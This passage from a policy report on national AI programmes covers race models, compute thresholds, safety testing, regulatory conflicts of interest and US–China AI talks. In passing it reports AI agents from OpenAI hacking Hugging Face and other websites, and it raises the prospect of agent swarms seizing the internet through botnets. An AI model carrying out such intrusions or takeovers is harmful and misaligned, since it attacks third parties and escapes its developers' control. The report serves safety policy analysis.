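| Slow, large | Best | Works, well below the frontier | Helps in bargaining |
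| Slow, small | About equal to free models | Best | Ordinary investment |

The chips are the best option in two scenarios, including the one closest to the present, and are useful in the other two. If the country had engineers who knew how, it could also set aside 10,000 of the chips for 90 days and do a training run the size of Sarvam's. The model is the best option only if progress slows and the premium opens up, but the frontier is now rising 19 points a year. The stake is the best option only for a country that already has an important supplier, and such a country can protect much of its position for almost nothing by screening foreign takeovers, as Leicht recommends.

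A sensible government would therefore spend most of the money on chips and a few hundred million dollars on a team that trains modest models. If open models began to disappear, the team could use more of the chips. The main risk is at the start, because the country needs American export licences for all 160,000 chips. The American government could not switch off delivered chips, but it could refuse to license the rest, so the country should order early.

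## Whether more builders make the race more dangerous

A national frontier model would also affect people outside the country that paid for it, because another strong developer may give the existing ones a reason to hurry. Developers are in a race, as the term is used here, if each gains by finishing first and can go faster by spending less on safety. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) describes how this can spiral. One company cuts its safety work to move up the ranking, which pushes the others down, so they cut theirs too. In the end, even the winner may gain little.

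### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. In it, *n* teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

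A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The number µ sets how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If µ is small, a team can overtake almost anyone by dropping its precautions.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. They all choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning, compared with losing to a rival, is worth *se* to it, so the gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is the extra risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which is ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

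$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}, \qquad \text{risk of disaster} = 1 - \frac{\mu}{en}$$

This holds only when µ is less than *en*, because otherwise every team takes full precautions. Extra teams make the race more dangerous because each team wins less often and so suffers less often from its own carelessness, while its reward for cutting corners stays the same.

If µ and *e* are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the risk of disaster is 50 per cent. Five teams each choose 0.2, and the risk is 80 per cent. The table applies the paper's formulas to other cases, keeping µ at 1.

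| What each team knows | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Less hostility between teams lowers the risk in every case. Knowing how capable the teams are raises it, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has a reason to drop precautions.

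More teams can also lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With µ at 5 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 3.0 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five, because only weak teams gamble and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

### Where national programmes depart from the model

National AI programmes break at least five of the model's assumptions:

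- **All teams draw their capability from the same range.** South Korea's main models score far below Claude Fable 5.2.
- **Only finishing first matters.** A government that wants a model it can keep running in a cut-off benefits from a working model even if twenty others are better.
- **Every team is equally hostile to every other.** India and Britain have little reason to treat an American success as a disaster, though a government that feared American domination might come close.
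- **Teams learn nothing from each other.** Followers distil from leaders and read their research.
- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** Anyone can download and misuse an open-weight model that finished fifth.

The last assumption makes the model too optimistic about followers, while the assumption of equal capability makes it too pessimistic. The version in which everyone's capability is known shows why, because the leader's safety level there is its lead over the runner-up divided by *e*. If *e* is 1, the leader's capability is 0.9 and the runner-up's is 0.6, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3. A newcomer with a capability of 0.2 changes nothing, but one with 0.8 lowers the leader's safety level to 0.1 and raises the risk of disaster from 70 to 90 per cent.

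### The worry, premise by premise

**More builders leave less time.** In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Gan (2026) models companies that divide their computing between serving customers, safety work and research on stronger models. A company that finishes earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company wipes out everyone's stake. Each company therefore takes into account only a fraction of the danger it adds by moving faster.

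In the model, the most dangerous stretch of development takes about 28 months with two equal companies and has a 53 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe. With three, it takes 18 months and the probability is 75 per cent. With four or five, it takes under 15 months and the probability is 81 per cent. The probability stops rising at four because the companies already devote as much of their computing to research as the model allows.

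Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the rest of the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. The direction of the effect is more informative than its size. The model also gives every company the same computing power, so the fourth company is much more like Google than Sarvam.

**Poorer builders spend less on safety.** President Trump's adviser David Sacks, arguing against regulation, wrote that audits and risk assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). If he is right, a national developer with a few dozen researchers will find them much harder to afford.

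Some experimental evidence suggests that those who fall behind take more risks. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on a game that paired 338 participants. A safe move advanced a player by one step and an unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also brought a larger immediate payoff, but they raised the player's chance of a setback after winning, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent.

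The researchers had predicted that a higher maximum would make people more careful, but players facing 90 per cent took as many unsafe moves as those facing 60. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that players were more likely to choose the unsafe move if their opponent had just done so, or if they were behind. The finding about players who were behind is fragile, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis took account of each player's first move. The players also risked only their own winnings, whereas an AI developer puts other people at risk.

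**More builders make a leak more likely.** Suppose each company has a 10 per cent chance a year of losing its weights to a thief, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 27 per cent with three companies and 47 per cent with six. Good security is also expensive. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and moved the training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). But a leak does damage only if the stolen model is better than the models anyone can download, and no national model outside the United States and China clearly is.

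**More builders make agreement harder.** *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety research. In Gan's model, if one of three companies slows to the pace that would suit them all and the others remain free to choose, the industry gets only 27 per cent of the reduction in risk that a rule binding all three would bring. An American law on the pace of development would not reach a frontier laboratory in Paris or Seoul.

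### Followers and the balance of power

Each of these premises is much weaker when the new builder is far behind. A distant follower does not make the leader hurry, and its own speed depends partly on the leader's. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if Chinese companies could not follow American ones closely. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist riding in another's slipstream, because they learn from American models, buy training data and practice environments more cheaply a few months later, and copy methods that American companies have already proved.

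If the leaders slowed down, followers would have less to copy and would slow down too. The estimate rests on thin evidence, since the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, derived much of it from the ratio of American to Chinese computing power. It also assumes that a lead depends on computing power, so a Chinese breakthrough in method would invalidate it. Still, middle powers have less computing power than China and depend at least as much on others' research, so the argument applies more strongly to them.

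Supporters of national models also say that more builders would reduce the concentration of power. Leicht imagines a future in which companies that own frontier systems become as powerful as any nation. In that future, three safe American companies might be bad for everybody else. Armstrong and colleagues' model barely captures this, because in it any successful AI is a good outcome except to the extent that teams resent each other. A middle power that fears domination is in effect a team with high enmity, which gives it a reason to enter the race and to cut corners once it is in.

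However, the two replies are hard to combine. A national model that is too far behind to speed up the race is also too far behind to check the winner's power. It can protect a country's public services if access to foreign models is cut off, but it won't stop a much stronger model from shifting the balance of power. A middle power that built a true rival to Claude or GPT would spread power more widely, but it would also add a serious competitor to the race. The case for such a project therefore depends on whether concentration of power or haste is the greater danger, and neither model helps answer that question.

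### At what distance a follower matters

A follower can add to the danger by making leaders hurry or by spreading dangerous abilities, and the relevant distance is different for each.

How far behind a rival can be and still make the leaders hurry depends on what the leaders believe. In Gan's model, each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning by about 1.08, so a company one year behind would have 40 per cent of a leader's odds, and one four years behind would have less than 3 per cent. Gan did not measure that rate but chose it to make the companies in the model race hard. Experience is a better guide. American politicians treat China as a rival although its models are about half a year behind, partly because it has a large economy and its own companies near the frontier. Mistral may be within a year of the leaders, but it has far less money and computing power.

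A newly published model gives attackers a new dangerous ability only if it beats the best model that anyone can already download, at least at the task they care about. In early December the best downloadable model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the frontier. Hardly any national model is likely to beat it soon. A specialised one could, so a national laboratory that trained an open model for biology would deserve more scrutiny than the model's rank on a general index suggests.

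This distance would grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their models. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, is nearly six months behind the frontier, so a national model five months behind would become the strongest one available to attackers. Tencent and Moonshot have already weakened the hacking abilities of their newest models. If others do the same, a European or Indian open-weight model without such limits could become the best hacking tool available, even if its general abilities looked mediocre.

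In September, Amodei (2026) worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over much of the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was extrapolating from the July attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face. If he is right, and downloadable models trail the frontier in hacking by the four to seven months the AI Security Institute estimates, people could download models with such abilities between July 2027 and April 2028. A national programme that takes two years to reach today's frontier would get there after that.

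### Rivalry and safety decisions in 2026

Several decisions this year show competition weakening promises about safety. In February Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out when it will hold back a model. It had promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, but under the new version it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves the same way when it knows its rivals' strength, taking precautions in proportion to its lead.

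In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing development across the whole frontier.

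Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. The four largest American laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. But Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, identified competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit, and President Trump as obstacles. Trump pushed back against the idea because his administration did not want to lose its lead over China.

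In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei runs the company that is winning and that the industry should not be trusted to regulate itself. A leader does gain if everyone agrees to hold their positions. That is a good reason to want someone else to set the rules, but it does not make slowing down a bad idea.

Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia agreed to internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and sets no limit on speed. Gan argues that it therefore leaves the race unchanged. Even if audits led every company to raise the share of its computing spent on safety from 5 to 25 per cent, the modelled risk would fall only from 75 to about 54 per cent, because the companies would also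 speed up their research. If they also followed a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 per cent.

Companies have gone further since October, but governments have not. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a federal law, including a speed limit on using AI to build more powerful AI. Axios reported that a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one. The same day, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far AI may surpass humans. On 2 December, Axios reported that eleven weeks had passed since Amodei's first essay without a new law. A bill from Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would ban superintelligence altogether, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

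Anthropic also delayed pre-training its next model from November to January, and Amodei said it would wait longer if security had not improved enough. The delay is the best evidence that competitive pressure does not always override caution. The company also moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work. It could take these steps because it led the Artificial Analysis index, had just raised $81.3 billion on the stock market, and was continuing its smaller research runs. A company in third place might have decided differently.

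Amodei still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks this objection is weak because the American lead is large enough. He also says the evaluators inside the companies have not received all the access they were promised.

The rivals in these arguments are American companies and China. Mistral, Sarvam and Upstage have so far had no visible effect on the pace at the frontier.

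### Safety tests of the national models

Much less is known about the safety of the national models than about their abilities. The published scores for Sarvam 105B cover ordinary tasks such as programming. It is unclear whether Sarvam has measured how much its models could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. The reported criteria that the Indian government's committees used to choose teams did not include safety.

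Cosine does not appear to have published any safety tests of **Lumen Sovereign**, or the security standards that the model will have to meet.

The EU has no model of its own to test because its joint laboratory has not started work. Comparisons of Mistral Large 4 with its rivals have covered its abilities. It is unclear whether Mistral tested the model for dangerous uses before release, and what it found. South Korea's ministry, which has the most formal system for judging national models, did not score safety separately.

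Outsiders could fill much of this gap without anyone's permission, because Mistral and Sarvam publish weights. The AI Security Institute, for example, could give the national models the hacking tasks it has already run on Chinese ones. Mistral Large 4 should come first, because it is closest to the best open models and so the most likely to give attackers new capabilities. A quick test of the weaker models would probably confirm that they add little danger, and would give their builders a baseline for the next version.

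## When the state both builds and regulates

The governments that pay for national models also write the safety rules for them. If a ministry has funded a model, announced it at a summit and plans to use it in its own offices, it stands to lose when a regulator delays the release. This can lead even officials acting in good faith to set a threshold a little high, accept the developer's own test results, or leave an awkward question until after the launch.

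Governments have dealt with the same conflict in nuclear power. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated reactors until Congress split it in 1974. Japan kept its nuclear safety agency inside the industry ministry until the Fukushima accident of 2011 and then set up an independent one.

The conflict affected negotiations over the EU's AI Act. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct in place of binding rules for general-purpose models, after Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied against strict rules. The final law kept binding duties but reserved the heaviest for models above a compute threshold. Epoch estimates that Mixtral 8x22B, which Mistral released four months after the political deal, was trained with less than a quarter of the threshold amount of compute.

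### What the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Its provider must document the model, give information about it to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open-source developers can skip the documentation if they don't charge for the model or restrict its use.

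Models with "systemic risk" face stricter duties, with no exemption for open-source developers. Their providers must test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The Act presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would soon pass this 2023 threshold and that the Commission had not committed to updating it, although experts and EU governments had urged it to. Raising the threshold would relieve European developers as well as American ones, so the Commission would be deciding how many of the companies it promotes should face its strictest rules.

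Developers have had these duties since 2 August 2025. A year later the Commission gained powers to enforce them, including fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In late August its AI Office sent the first formal requests for information. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security and independent evaluations, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission has not named the recipients of the safety requests, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats Mistral like its American rivals. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details of their safety incidents, which isn't evidence of bias because the incidents were theirs.

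The Commission's structure is better evidence of a conflict. Henna Virkkunen's portfolio covers both technological sovereignty and security, so the official who regretted the delay to the gigafactories also speaks for the AI Office. The guidelines provide for "close informal cooperation" during training, partly to ensure "timely market placement". A regulator can reasonably want safe products to reach the market on time, but that aim also gives it a reason to sympathize with a developer near its launch date.

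### Three kinds of European model

Mistral can easily reach the threshold. On the assumptions used earlier for Sarvam, the 18,000 Blackwells planned for its French platform would perform 10²⁵ FLOP in about six and a half days. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, Mistral said in 2025 that it would follow the EU's voluntary code of practice, while Meta refused. The code's safety chapter calls for developers of systemic-risk models to assess them before putting them on the market.

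Mistral could still contest the classification. The Act reserves it for models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and Mistral Large 4 trails those by more than three months. Mistral would have to prove its case without relying on its safeguards, and it would owe the stricter duties until the Commission agreed. It would also have to argue that it is not at the frontier, while selling itself as Europe's answer to OpenAI. The Commission would have conflicting interests, since it would like Mistral to be at the frontier but would also like to spare it the burden of the stricter duties.

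The Act does not exempt a laboratory for being public. Its definition of a provider includes public authorities, and under the guidelines a consortium or its coordinator may be the provider of a jointly developed model. The EU's joint laboratory, EFAI, would therefore have the same duties as Mistral if it placed a model on the market. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used only for research before release, and "placing on the market" means supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. If EFAI published weights purely as research, it could argue that it had not placed the model on the market. A fine would also be less effective against EFAI, a non-profit with little turnover. The maximum would be €15 million, and some of that money would have come from the governments behind the fine.

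**A distilled model** may avoid the stricter duties altogether. Suppose that a European team pre-trains a student with 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2.5, and then trains it on answers from its own copy of Kimi K3. The guidelines leave out the compute that trained the teacher. They count the compute that generates private training data, including discarded answers. Generating a token takes roughly two operations for each weight the model uses, which for K3's 2.8 trillion weights is at most 5.6 × 10¹² FLOP. A data set the size of DeepSeek's for R1 would add

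$$4.3 \times 10^{9} \times 5.6 \times 10^{12} \approx 2.4 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is about a quarter of 1 per cent of the threshold. The team would have to generate about 750 billion tokens to reach 10²⁵, nearly twice Lambert's highest estimate for the exchanges that Anthropic attributes to two Chinese companies. If the answers were already public, they would add nothing.

A student model can learn hacking from a much larger model and still fall below the threshold. Developers also calculate their own compute, and the guidelines accept an error of 30 per cent, so a reported 9 × 10²⁴ could really be 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. Uuk summarises an open letter to EU leaders that objects to basing the strictest duties on providers' own declarations and asks the EU to build the capacity to check their compute figures.

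The Commission can close the gap by designating a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Its conflict of interest matters most here, because the threshold applies automatically to every developer, while designation singles out one, possibly one that trained on computing time the EU paid for. If the Commission's planned equity fund held shares in that developer, the Commission would be deciding whether to burden a company it had invested in.

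### The duties that the EU delayed

In July 2026 the EU postponed a different set of rules in the Act, those for "high-risk" uses such as recruitment and credit scoring. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*, which is evidence against the suspicion that the EU weakens any rules that bind its own developers.

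The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) formally attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected, rather than to competitiveness. In the proposal, the European Commission had also warned of "slowing down innovation". The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one standard had appeared. The delay helps Mistral indirectly, because a bank that wants to use its model for credit decisions has 16 more months to prepare.

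The next round of simplification may be motivated by competitiveness instead. In November, Ursula von der Leyen welcomed the industrial AI blueprint, which asks for simpler rules, and said AI could help Europe "close its competitiveness gap", IO+ reported.

### Britain and India

Britain has no law specifically for frontier AI. Cosine does not have to test Lumen Sovereign for dangerous abilities or tell anyone the results. British banks that use it will answer to their financial regulators for how they use it, but those regulators do not supervise model developers.

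The AI Security Institute, which would be the natural tester, and the Sovereign AI fund are both inside government. The institute has shown candour by publishing an unflattering account of an attack that began in one of its own evaluations. But its best-known findings so far have been about American and Chinese models, and a bad result for those does British ministers little harm. It doesn't appear to have published a bad result for a model its own government supports.

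India's government has a more direct financial interest. Its funding for Sarvam and Soket will reportedly convert into shares, so it stands to lose money if either company has to withdraw a model. The IT ministry runs the programme that funds them and also published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. The guidelines propose no new AI law for now and rely on existing statutes and voluntary commitments by companies. One of their principles favours responsible innovation over cautionary restraint. They appear to set no extra duties, such as additional testing, for models built with public money.

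The ministry once tried a stricter approach. On 1 March 2024 it told online platforms to obtain government permission before offering untested AI models to Indian users. The cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission on 7 March, and on 15 March the ministry dropped the requirement after start-ups protested. The protests are enough to explain the reversal, so the timing is weak evidence that the mission influenced it, but the government has not proposed a similar requirement since it began paying for models. India's AI safety institute is part of the same mission, whose budget allots about ₹20 crore to safe and trusted AI, or 1 per cent of what it allots to foundation models.

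### A failed test a week before launch

Suppose a national developer plans to publish a model's weights next Monday, and the minister has already accepted an invitation to the launch. This week the developer's testers find that the model can break into a simulated company network unaided, and that a user could remove its refusals in an afternoon.

| Model | Who would know | Who could stop the release |
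|---|---|---|
| EU, above 10²⁵ FLOP | Developer, and the AI Office if told | Developer, possibly the Commission |
| EU, distilled and below it | Developer | Developer; the Commission would probably have to designate the model first |
| UK | Developer, and the AI Security Institute if invited | Developer; ministers only by persuasion or through funding |
| India | Developer, and the ministry if told | Developer; the ministry mainly as funder and future shareholder |

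Only the EU has a regulator with specific legal powers over the model itself, and even that regulator, the AI Office, might not learn of the failed test in time. Providers must report serious incidents, such as harm to people or theft of the weights, but a bad laboratory result does not count as one. The AI Office expects developers of systemic-risk models to report proactively, but it would be relying on the developer to be honest when it had strong reasons not to be.

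It is also unclear whether the Commission could act before the launch. Stan (2026) wrote in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that it can evaluate models before release. The European Commission's *Article 93* lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but the Act defines a provider as someone who places a model on the market, and this developer has not yet done so. The developer could argue that the power starts only on Monday. The Commission would reply that the guidelines date a model's life from the start of pre-training and require notification before training ends. A court would probably need much longer than a week to decide.

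An evaluation would also take time. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people in July, and they also have to watch OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. An official would instead telephone Mistral and ask it to wait. Mistral would probably agree, because refusing would damage a relationship it needs for years. If it published anyway, a recall would remove the official download but none of the copies.

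Cosine's plan is safer in this one respect, because Cosine intends to install Lumen Sovereign on the machines of known customers and could ask each of them to stop using it. Neither India's nor Britain's government could be sure of using the law to stop a release to the whole internet within a week. The United States stopped one in June with 90 minutes' notice, using export controls against a company in which it had no stake.

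### Remedies

An independent evaluator would need a legal right to test publicly funded models before release, a budget that the sponsoring ministry does not control, and the power to delay a launch for a fixed period. The usual objection is that too few people can do the work. The European Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that outside evaluators are still developing and that their methods may be inconsistent, and a small country that divided its experts between a developer and a regulator might end up with two weak teams. As a compromise, the EU's draft procedures, described in Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, would let the Commission bring independent experts into its evaluations. This would improve the evidence, but the Commission would still make the decision.

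**Foreign testers** have no stake in the model's success. Britain's AI Security Institute could test Mistral's next model, and the EU's AI Office could test Lumen Sovereign. A government that built a model to escape foreign control will hesitate to show it to another state before release, and the tester could use what it learned to find weaknesses in that government's systems. Testers can do much of their testing through an API, without holding the weights, which reduces that danger. An arrangement among middle powers seems less fragile than Britain's with Washington, because each side would have a model for the other to test.

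**Funding conditions** could work soonest, since they need no new law. India could require testing in return for its chip subsidies, Britain for time on Isambard-AI, and the seven EFAI states for their GPU-hours. But the ministry with the conflict of interest would enforce the condition, and could waive it for a launch it wanted. A contract could prevent this by withholding the last instalment until a named outside tester has reported. The EU already pays for gigafactories in instalments, and only once they are working. Funding conditions would bind most national programmes as they are now, but not a developer that no longer needs the money, as may soon be true of Mistral.

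**Public reports** would let outsiders see whether a government had ignored a warning. Developers object that a detailed account of a dangerous ability helps attackers, and that a duty to publish failures encourages them to test less. Both objections are serious, but they are weaker against a short report that names the tester, the abilities tested, the pass mark set in advance, the result and whoever approved the release. A required list of tests would deal with the second objection. The Commission must protect the business secrets it collects, but it could publish these details about a model and say which companies it has questioned. Without this information, Mistral's competitors have to trust that the Commission is impartial.

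## International agreements and joint projects

To protect itself from dangerous foreign models, a government needs agreements with other governments, because even good regulation of its own developers isn't enough. Governments are pursuing or discussing three approaches: talks between Washington and Beijing, coalitions of middle powers, and forums open to every state. The prospects of each depend on which states have to join, what can be verified, and how much a member gains by cheating or leaving.

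### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

An agreement on frontier models currently needs only two members, because US and Chinese companies build nearly all of them. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to AI incidents. His proposal left out chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). China's commerce ministry counts that week's meeting as the first AI dialogue between the two countries and says it was part of their trade talks, according to *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (Qin, 2026).

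On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a continuing dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, and the Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the two statements, which are almost identical except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI". The day before, Trump had posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026).

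Neither government has defined what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, a hack carried out with AI or a market crash, and who will answer the calls. The two governments do need a channel, as OpenAI has admitted that its agents hacked into several websites. If American AI agents broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would have to persuade Beijing that it had not ordered an attack. A hotline would let Washington deny this quickly, but it would not prove that the denial was true.

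Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains this. China's account commits both countries to keeping AI under human control but mentions no limits on weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden agreed that humans must decide on the use of nuclear weapons, so the new understanding would go further if Beijing shares Bessent's reading of it.

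Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes. It is also unclear whether an officer would have to approve every strike or only the operation as a whole. An army that broke the rule could act faster than its enemy, which might never discover the violation.

The second dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published an account of it by early December. Bessent had said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Three days before the meeting, Abiri (2026) proposed in *中美人工智能对话,下一步该谈什么* that the two sides discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

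Testing and reporting are more promising subjects for an agreement than the pace of development. At a forum in Hong Kong after the American companies' essays of 30 November, Gao Wen, who sits on a national AI advisory committee in China, rejected a general slowdown. He would restrict only systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, suggested safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. These are advisers' opinions and don't commit Beijing. Kyle Chan of Brookings told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

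The dialogue is part of the trade talks, which gives it experienced negotiators but means a quarrel over tariffs or chips could end it. The tariff truce expires on 10 January 2027. Guo Shan, an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, thinks a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China has already made safety talks less likely, because Chinese officials see infighting in Washington and don't know whom to deal with. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, and told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules.

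### What middle powers can add from outside

Middle powers are not part of the dialogue between Washington and Beijing, even though the websites that OpenAI's agents broke into included an Australian government data portal. They could ask both governments to warn them whenever an incident reaches their systems. Such warnings would take little effort and would give both governments some practice in describing incidents to others.

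Middle powers could also supply testers. If Washington and Beijing compare ways of testing models, they will need results that both trust, and neither has much reason to trust the other's. The British AI Security Institute has the skill, but it lost access to American models this autumn, reportedly at the White House's request, so Beijing might not regard it as independent. A team from several countries would be easier to accept.

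In a joint statement, the Dutch and Chinese foreign ministers supported multilateral rules for military AI, a role for the United Nations and close dialogue on export controls, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad (2026), which cites the South China Morning Post. Unlike Trump and Xi, the ministers put their position on military AI in writing, but the statement contains nothing an inspector could check. China is probably more interested in the Dutch machines that make advanced chips than in Dutch views on military AI.

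### Buying and building together

Brookings makes the fullest case for a coalition of middle powers. Europe, Japan and South Korea would share what needs scale, such as large training runs, computing centres and carefully governed data, and each would keep control of its own applications. The coalition would concentrate on AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and factories, where buyers care who operates the system and under which country's law. It would not copy general-purpose models that it can download.

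The proposal relies mainly on public purchasing. Governments would promise a fixed share of their spending in certain categories for a fixed period, and suppliers could borrow against the promised orders. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. One per cent of that would be €20 billion, twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Countries would receive rights to the shared computing and intellectual property in proportion to their contributions. Large decisions would require a supermajority, so no single member could block them.

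Partners could check most of this, since it consists of contracts and payments. A member might still cheat by buying a cheaper Chinese or American system while its own companies kept selling to its partners. Brookings proposes making access to the shared chips and markets depend on continued contributions.

The weakest step is getting governments to commit the money and place the orders. Brookings estimates the cost at several hundred billion dollars, of which existing European and national sources could plausibly supply only tens of billions. Trade rules also limit how far governments can favour one another's suppliers, with exceptions for security.

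Washington could pull members away as well. Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter telling 35 governments that they could not combine membership of Pax Silica, the American supply chain declaration, with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese organisation, but the wording would also cover a coalition of allies. It is not known whether the department sent the letter. More subtly, Washington could offer one member better access to restricted models. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy expect allies to lobby for higher tiers of access if the gap between the best models and the rest grows.

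Brookings would start small, with Japan's Noetra, which is developing models for robots and industry with money from 44 companies and organisations. Noetra plans a cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia Rubin chips. On the assumptions used for Sarvam, the cluster could perform about 2.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, even if a Rubin were no faster than a Blackwell. That is nearly three times Sarvam's planned run and about two-fifths of Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Noetra expects its first main model around the 2028 financial year, and it too depends on American export licences.

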